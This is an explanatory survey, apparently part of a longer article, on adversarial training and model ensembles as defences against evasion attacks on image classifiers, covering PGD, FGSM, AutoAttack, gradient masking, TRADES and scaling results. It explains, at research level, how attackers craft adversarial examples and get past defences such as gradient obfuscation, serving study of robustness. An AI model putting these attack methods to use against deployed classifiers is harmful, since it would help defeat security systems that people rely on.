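# Adversarial training and model ensembles as defences against evasion attacks on image classifiers

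## Evasion attacks and how defences are measured

Adversarial training and model ensembles are two ways to protect an image classifier against evasion attacks. An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes such as "dog" or "lorry". An evasion attack alters a picture so that the trained network gives it the wrong label, without changing the network itself. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

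Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice, and they succeeded on every picture they tried, in every network they studied. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with noise that left the digits barely readable, but it fell to 0% with adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size.

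Most experiments on defences use one of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes and is a much harder test.

### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat, so researchers set a limit called the perturbation budget (ε). It usually applies to the L∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of every pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. Under a budget of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, the attacker can change every number in the image by up to 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Experiments on ImageNet often use 4/255.

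In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed why such small changes can matter. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Moving one of them by 8/255 typically shifts the total by about 0.03m, but moving all of them shifts it by about 96m. Random noise has much less effect because the shifts it causes mostly cancel out. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

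Researchers set the budget for convenience, and real attackers need not stay within it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call such budgets "highly limited" as a model of real threats. They still use them because they are precise enough to test, and because a classifier that fails under a tight budget will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

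### Finding an adversarial example

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker who has the weights can apply the same calculus to the picture. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step:

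xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y its correct label, L the loss and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used steps of 2 and a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10, on the 0–255 scale. Suppose a pixel's original value is 120 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, say 123. Three steps take the value to 125, 127 and 129, and the projection brings the last back to 128. Attackers often repeat the procedure from different starting points in case one run gets stuck.

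The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the one-step form. It takes a single step of size ε from the unaltered image to the edge of the budget, so it needs very little compute. It works well only where the direction that raises the loss at the original image still raises it at a distance of ε, and on many networks that direction does not.

### What the attacker knows

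PGD and FGSM in this form are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker has the whole network, including its weights. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but can, for example, send the target many slightly different pictures and watch how its answers change. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides these query-based attacks into those that use the network's numerical scores and those that use only the final label.

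The other option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute network and submits it to the target. Its success depends heavily on the method. Wang and colleagues built examples on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with a generous budget of 16/255. Plain repeated FGSM misled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of pictures, but it misled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on only 36.5% and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. GRA, a method built for transfer, misled the last two on 84.6% and 46.3%. Testing a defence only against transferred examples from plain repeated FGSM therefore tests it against a weak attack.

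An adaptive attacker designs the attack for a particular defence. Some defences clean each picture before classifying it, using an operation that has no usable gradient, so standard PGD stalls. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got past such defences by running the cleaning step as normal but treating it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough, since a cleaned picture is nearly the same as the original. Against defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

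Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", and they borrow from cryptography the rule that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Many defences are still tested without adaptive attacks, partly because these attacks take skilled work. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tested how well AI agents could do that work, and the best combination of agents broke 37% of real published defences. Those agents used models such as Claude Opus 4, so current models would probably break more.

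### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack alters the images within a stated budget. Researchers normally report both, because a defence that greatly lowers clean accuracy may be useless in practice.

The attack has to be part of the statement. Mądry and colleagues measured one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained on attacked pictures, against several attackers with the same budget of 8/255:

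| Attack | Network the attacker used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on unaltered pictures | 86.0% |

The network looks almost immune in the last row because the substitute had different weaknesses from the target, so most examples built on it failed to fool the target. An attacker with the target's own weights brings accuracy down to 45.8%. Conversely, a defence that makes its own gradients unreliable can score well against white-box PGD but badly against transfer or query attacks, which do not need those gradients. In principle, white-box robustness covers the black-box case, since anyone with the weights can also run a black-box attack,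 but black-box robustness gives no assurance about white-box attacks.

Even the lowest figure in the table is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. A picture counts as robust if the network labels every permitted version of it correctly. Counting only whole-number changes, a CIFAR-10 picture has roughly 17 options for each of 3,072 values, or about 10 to the power 3,780 versions, which is too many to check. A successful attack proves that a picture is not robust, but a failed attack may have missed a version that the network mislabels, so a better attack can only lower the figure. A lower limit requires a mathematical proof, known as certified robustness.

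### AutoAttack

PGD can miss adversarial examples, which makes a network appear more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to two of PGD's settings, the fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. A defender can cause this by multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant, which doesn't make the network any safer.

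Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that nobody has to tune:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine likeliest wrong classes. This loss divides the gap between the scores of the correct and the wrong class by another difference between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves it unchanged.
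- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, a query-based method that makes up to 5,000 random trials and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from published defences this way. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one network, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it fell by 3 points to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% with the new loss.

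AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's main public ranking, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It still finds failures that long PGD runs miss. For eleven of the ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower than under 100 steps of PGD, at a budget of 4/255. But AutoAttack applies the same attacks to every defence, so it is not adaptive. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and an unusual defence may need an attack of its own.

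### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model look more robust than it is, because gradient-based attacks fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking, and adaptive attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training, also among the nine, showed no masking. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 47%, in line with its designers' claims.

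Athalye and colleagues give five warning signs, each of which describes something that could not happen if the attack were working properly:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps. More steps should never make an attack weaker.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no budget at all fails to reach 100% success. Such an attacker could turn every picture into the same plain grey.
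- Random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

One CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested shows the second sign clearly. The two forms of Auto-PGD left its accuracy at 39.99% and 32.34%, and FAB did not reduce it at all. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds a sixth sign, a very large drop in accuracy between a one-step attack and stronger ones. More steps should help the attacker somewhat, but if the one-step attack achieves almost nothing by comparison, the gradient at the original picture was probably useless. The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that a defence is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object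 to the habit of treating the original five signs as a complete test, because some defences, especially those that inject random noise, can mask gradients without showing them.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

Transfer attacks work because separately trained networks share weaknesses. In early work on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues found that examples built on one small digit classifier caused another with different layer sizes to misclassify 20.3% of pictures, while larger random noise caused no errors. Examples also transferred between networks trained on entirely separate sets of pictures.

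Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an explanation for adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. It might be a texture that is more common in pictures of cats but too faint for people to see, and that a change of a few units per pixel can reverse. Ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label, so networks learn both robust and non-robust features.

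To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training picture until an ordinary trained network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that any person would still recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

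The new network scored 63.3% when the wrong labels had been random, compared with 95.3% for normal training. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, it should have scored about 10%, the rate of random guessing. The alterations might have raised the score by carrying a little robust information about the new class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh that found a small leak of this kind. Such a leak is less able to explain the result of a second version of the experiment, in which every class had one fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might be labelled "cats". Anything the network learned from the visible dog would lower its test score, yet it still scored 43.7%. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real pictures.

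The same idea accounts for transfer, since networks that learn from similar pictures tend to pick up the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures from a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also misled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran, for example, had built some that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) later argued that non-robust features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, which would make the two kinds less distinct than the definitions suggest. The finding on transfer matters for any defence that relies on several networks, because training them separately may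 not be enough to give them different weaknesses.

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images so that it relies less on features that a small change can reverse. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, in the hope that no single perturbation will mislead enough of them to change the result. If the networks have different weaknesses, the ensemble may be robust even when none of them has been trained to be robust on its own.

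## The case for adversarial training

Supporters of adversarial training argue that a network becomes robust when it stops relying on patterns that a tiny change can reverse. Defences that clean the image or hide the gradient leave that reliance in place, so a better attack can still exploit it. Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked images, where relying on these patterns raises the loss, so the network learns to rely on them less.

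### The objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues gave the method the form it still has. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here E is the average over pictures x with correct labels y, and δ is the change to the picture. For fixed weights, the attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most. The defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the average loss low even under these changes.

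A low enough worst-case loss on a picture would guarantee that no attack within the budget could change the network's label. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If the worst-case loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, then p stays above one half for every permitted change, so the correct label is always the most probable.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it. One training step goes like this:

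1. Take a batch of training pictures, for example 128 of them.
2. Attack the current network on each picture. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using the original correct labels.
4. Treat the attacked pictures as fixed and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the last step as θ ← θ − η · (1/N) Σ ∇θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), where N is the number of pictures, δᵢ is the change found for picture i, and η is a small number that sets the size of the update. The update changes the network, so the next batch needs a new attack.

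The fourth step treats the worst change as fixed, although it shifts when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst change gives a valid direction for reducing the maximum loss. Its conditions do not quite hold here, since these networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiment, and found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

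A more serious worry is that PGD might miss the change to an image that most increases the loss, and the network would then train on the wrong examples. To check, Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will also resist any other attack that relies on gradients of the loss.

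Adversarial training also needs a larger network than ordinary training does, because the boundary between classes becomes more complicated when every permitted version of a picture has to fall on the right side of it. Some small digit classifiers that could learn the ordinary task assigned every picture to the same class when trained against PGD.

### What the training penalises

For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact solution, which shows what adversarial training changes. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the classifier decides by the sign of w·x + b. It is right when y(w·x + b) is positive, so the attacker wants to make that number as small as possible. Changing pixel value i by δᵢ adds y·wᵢ·δᵢ to it. The most damaging choice is δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), which subtracts ε|wᵢ|. Over all the pixel values, the attacker subtracts ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is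 the sum of the absolute weights:

min over δ of y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

This is the same quantity as the ε × m × n of Goodfellow and colleagues, since n weights of average size m have a sum of m × n. With the usual logistic loss, adversarial training minimises the average of

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

Ordinary training minimises the same expression without the last term. Adversarial training therefore penalises exactly the classifier's sensitivity to the attack.

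Suppose an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A faint texture that shifts 1,000 values by 0.01 each towards the correct class adds 10 to that class's score if all the weights are 1, but the attacker can subtract 31. With the same weights, a clearly visible patch that shifts 50 values by 0.3 each adds 15, and the attacker can subtract only 1.6. Ordinary training therefore encourages a classifier to use both patterns, while adversarial training encourages it to use only the patch. Ilyas and colleagues would call the texture a non-robust feature and the patch a robust one.

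For a deep network the result holds only approximately. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, the worst-case loss is about L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, so one could penalise the size of the gradient directly instead of running an attack. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) studies training of this kind. A gradient penalty can fail where the approximation is poor. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, tested an early version on CIFAR-10 and found 95.34% accuracy on clean images but 0% after 20 steps of PGD.

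The derivation also helps explain a common objection, that adversarial training protects only against the kind of change used in training. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change (the L2 norm) instead of the largest change to any pixel value (the L∞ norm), the attacker subtracts ε‖w‖₂, the budget times the Euclidean length of the weights. Training against L∞ attacks does not penalise this quantity directly. Suppose the absolute weights sum to 10. Their Euclidean length is 0.32 if they are spread evenly over 1,000 pixel values and 3.2 if they are spread evenly over ten. The L∞ penalty is the same in both cases, but the second classifier is ten times as sensitive to an L2 attack.

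Measurements on deep networks support the objection. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across norms for ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50 networks generalise across structural variations but not across colour distributions. Even against the same kind of perturbation used in training, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier dropped sharply just beyond the training budget.

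The adversarial training objective works with any set of permitted changes, so training can also include L2 attacks or colour shifts. However, developers have to specify each kind of change in advance and do extra training to cover it.

### TRADES

The best-known variant is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues designed to control the balance between clean and robust accuracy. They start from an identity:

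robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the boundary between classes for an attacker to push them across it.

Reducing a classifier's natural error can increase its robust error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which each image is a single number between 0 and 1, and the two classes alternate in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can always move a point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack changes its answer, so its robust error is also 50%. The example proves that the two errors can conflict, but not that real photographs have this structure.

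The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second compares the network's predictions before and after the attack and penalises any difference, whether or not the first prediction was right. In practice the second term is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The factor 1/λ sets how much robustness counts. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and measured robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD:

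| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy worsens as the value increases. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 5.9.

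TRADES, using a larger network, reached 56.6% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. It also won the defence track of a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the final labels. However, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines cases in which standard tests overestimate the robustness of networks trained with TRADES.

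### The re-test with AutoAttack

When Croce and Hein re-tested published defences with AutoAttack in 2020, standard adversarial training and its close relatives lost little. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy as first reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
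| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| ME-Net, without adversarial training | 87.2% | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 91.0% | 47.6% | 9.9% |

ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. JEM-10 is a classifier that also learns to model the distribution of images. Neither method forces the classifier to stop using non-robust features, and both lost more than half of their reported robustness. A version of ME-Net with adversarial training was more robust, at 26.3%, but far less robust than plain adversarial training.

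Not every defence called adversarial training worked well. Bilateral adversarial training, which makes its training examples with a single step, lost 40 points. High clean accuracy was a warning sign. Of the CIFAR-10 networks tested at exactly 8/255, all ten with clean accuracy above 89.9% had less than 37% accuracy under AutoAttack. None of the ten most robust networks at that budget lost more than 6 points. Croce and Hein concluded that the most robust defences were variations on Mądry and colleagues' method or fine-tuned versions of it.

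These results are also relevant to the objection that networks overfit to the attack used in training. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) say adversarial training is still the "gold standard" among training-time defences, but warn that a network may learn to resist only the type of noise it has seen. Single-step training can fail in this way. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), two single-step methods had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 12/255, despite 80% and 62% accuracy on clean images.

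Networks trained on many-step PGD resist attacks much better. Mądry and colleagues trained their network only on seven-step PGD, yet AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, lowered its accuracy by just 3 percentage points more than earlier attacks had. This is good evidence for their conjecture about gradient-based attacks, as long as the attacker makes only changes of the kind and size used in training.

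### The best results so far

RobustBench publishes standard AutoAttack scores and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top CIFAR-10 entry has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. The top ImageNet entry has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. Both entries date from 2024, and Bunzel found no newer network on the leaderboard in July 2026. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting.

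Both records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified existing adversarially trained networks without retraining them. The method computes the average of each internal signal over the training set. When a new image produces a value close to that average, the modified network replaces the value with the average, which blocks small variations that an attacker could use. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with clean accuracy nearly unchanged.

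The gain suggests that adversarial training weakens non-robust features without removing them, which is how Amini and colleagues interpret it. However, the replacement step has a gradient of zero near the average, so gradient-based attacks get less information from the modified network. Some of the gain could therefore be gradient masking, which makes the original CIFAR-10 network's 73.71% the safer figure.

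That network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Much of its robustness comes from synthetic data. Image generators can produce almost unlimited numbers of new CIFAR-10-style pictures. The previous generation of defences used up to 50 million of them, and the record before 2024 was about 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million different synthetic pictures and a larger network. Another of their networks, trained only on synthetic pictures, reached 71.7%.

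Network size and the amount of training data have to grow together. Bartoldson and colleagues found that an earlier record-holding network, with 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more data with the same compute, reached 71.59%.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists results for WideResNet-34-10, the design that Zhang and colleagues used for TRADES in 2019. At this smaller scale, two methods from 2025 and 2026 have about 86% clean accuracy and 48–49% under AutoAttack, slightly better than TRADES on clean images and worse on attacked ones. Much of the progress at the top of the leaderboard since 2019 therefore seems to come from more data and larger models.

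### The cost in clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy, while the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Bunzel looked for the same gap in 186 robust models from RobustBench, comparing each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and with the best ordinary network on record:

| Benchmark (L∞ attacks) | Average gap to a matched ordinary network | Clean accuracy of the top robust entry | Best ordinary network |
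|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.6 points | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.5 points | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 has images similar to those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The matched figures for both datasets are approximate, because Bunzel often had to use a related design when nobody had published a result for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap is 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on CIFAR-10.

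The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks has narrowed as data and networks have grown. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust entries rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes one way to use more data, in which an ordinary network labels extra pictures and the robust network learns to reproduce those labels on both the clean and the attacked versions. Another approach mixes a robust network with a standard one. On CIFAR-10, a system of this kind comes closest to the best ordinary network, with a gap of 4.3 points.

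Whether adversarial training is worth the remaining loss of accuracy on unattacked pictures depends on how often attacks occur. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without robust training to below 10% accuracy. If we assume for simplicity that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets every attacked picture wrong, the top robust entry makes fewer mistakes overall once more than about 7% of pictures are attacked. On ImageNet, this break-even point is about 16%. It is lower where a mistake under attack does more harm than an ordinary one, as it may at a security checkpoint. Adversarial training is probably not worthwhile for a photo-sorting app that nobody has a reason to attack.

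### Compute and the limits of scale

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because every update requires an attack first. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. Some versions need less, and two of them scored 41.5% and 43.2% in Croce and Hein's re-test, close to the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' network. Once trained, the network takes no longer to classify a picture than an ordinary network of the same design.

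More compute does buy more robustness, but the returns diminish. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic data of perfect quality, it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. With good synthetic pictures, the best use of extra compute is to increase N and D at about the same rate. Poor pictures raise the floor and make additional data less useful.

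The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end 2024 AI chips. The record network used a little over 10²¹. An extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and it assumes today's training methods and network designs. It still strongly suggests that scaling up current methods is not a practical way to reach human performance.

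No later study has repeated this analysis on a larger scale for adversarial training. The closest study is by Zimmerli and colleagues, who compared 36 vision models trained with supervised, self-supervised and contrastive methods on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Using ten times more data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and making the model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images beat others trained on far more images, which agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that data quality matters.

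The test itself may partly explain the predicted ceiling. AutoAttack fooled the 73.71% network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the AI model GPT-4 classify the attacked versions. They judged 727 invalid because the pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. If people got all the other test pictures right, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%.

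The deceptive pictures are some of the best evidence for the view behind adversarial training, although three colleagues are a very small sample. To fool this network, the attack sometimes had to change what a person sees, as one would expect if the network relied on the same features as people. In the other 1,902 pictures, the correct object was still recognisable but the network got it wrong, so its shift towards those features is far from complete.

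## The case for ensembles of differing networks

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on non-robust features, which lowers clean accuracy because those features help classify ordinary pictures. Supporters of ensembles would rather keep these features and have each member rely on different ones, so that a perturbation that fools one member leaves most of the others unaffected. Averaging the members' predictions also tends to raise clean accuracy, because networks rarely all make the same mistake.

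### What averaging removes

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work and where it stops working. Suppose each member is a linear classifier with one weight for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and the budget is 8/255. Each weight is the sum of a shared part and a private part. The shared part is 0.005 in every member, because all of them learned from the same pictures. The private part is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, because each member started training from different random weights.

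As with any linear classifier, the most an attacker can take off the score of the correct class is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the average of K members, the shared part of each weight is still 0.005, but the private parts partly cancel out, and their standard deviation shrinks to 0.01/√K. The worst-case drop in the score therefore shrinks as well:

| Members | Worst-case drop | Worst-case drop if there were no shared part |
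|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 0.48 | 0 |

Averaging removes weaknesses particular to individual members but leaves those they share. Suppose every member gives the correct class a lead of 0.7 on some picture. An attacker can fool any one member, but not the average of four. If the lead is only 0.45, the attacker can fool an ensemble of any size. Sixteen members already remove almost everything that averaging can. If the members shared no weaknesses, the drop in the lead that an attacker can cause would halve each time the ensemble grew fourfold. Most work on ensemble defences therefore tries to reduce the weaknesses members share instead of simply adding members.

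With the same numbers, an attacker lowers the ensemble's average score more by targeting the average than by targeting one member. The best perturbation against one member lowers that member's score by 0.86 but each of the others by only about 0.18, because it matches their weights only through the shared part. The average of four members then falls by about 0.35, compared with 0.56 when the attacker computes the perturbation from the average itself.

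### Ten ordinary networks

Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, tested ensembles of ten small convolutional networks, averaging their output probabilities. They tried four ways of making the members differ: different random starting weights, slightly different designs, noise added to the training pictures, and bagging. In bagging, each member trains on its own random sample, which is as large as the original training set but can include the same picture several times, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct pictures.

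On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the ensembles were 4.6 to 6.0 percentage points more accurate than their single members. Strauss and colleagues knew of no other defence that improved accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures. They also compared bagging with adversarial training in its early single-step form, which uses FGSM examples for half of the loss:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under iterated FGSM |
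|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 79.8% | 17.8% | 11.9% |
| One network, adversarial training | 77.1% | 17.8% | 31.1% |
| Ten networks, bagging | 84.2% | 35.7% | 71.7% |
| Ten networks, bagging and adversarial training | 83.2% | 50.1% | 70.2% |

The budget was 0.03 (just under 8/255) for FGSM and 0.02 for the iterated attack. The results for both bagging and adversarial training are unreliable, although bagging appears to do better in every column.

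The adversarially trained network scored 17.78% under FGSM, the same as the undefended one. On handwritten digits it did slightly worse than an undefended network, at 35.9% against 37.9%. Since it was trained on FGSM attacks, either the training failed or the table contains an error. Either way, the figures are weak evidence about how adversarial training performs when done well.

The iterated attack on the ensemble also went wrong. The bagging ensemble kept 71.7% accuracy when the attack followed the average of the ten members' gradients, but only 56.2% when it followed the gradient of just one member. An attacker who uses all ten members has more information and should do at least as well, so the higher figure reflects a failed search for adversarial examples. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the members' gradients pointed towards different maxima and blocked one another. The attack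 could not make up for steps in conflicting directions, because its eight steps of 0.0025 add up to exactly the budget of 0.02. A pixel value could reach the edge of the budget only if all eight steps went the same way.

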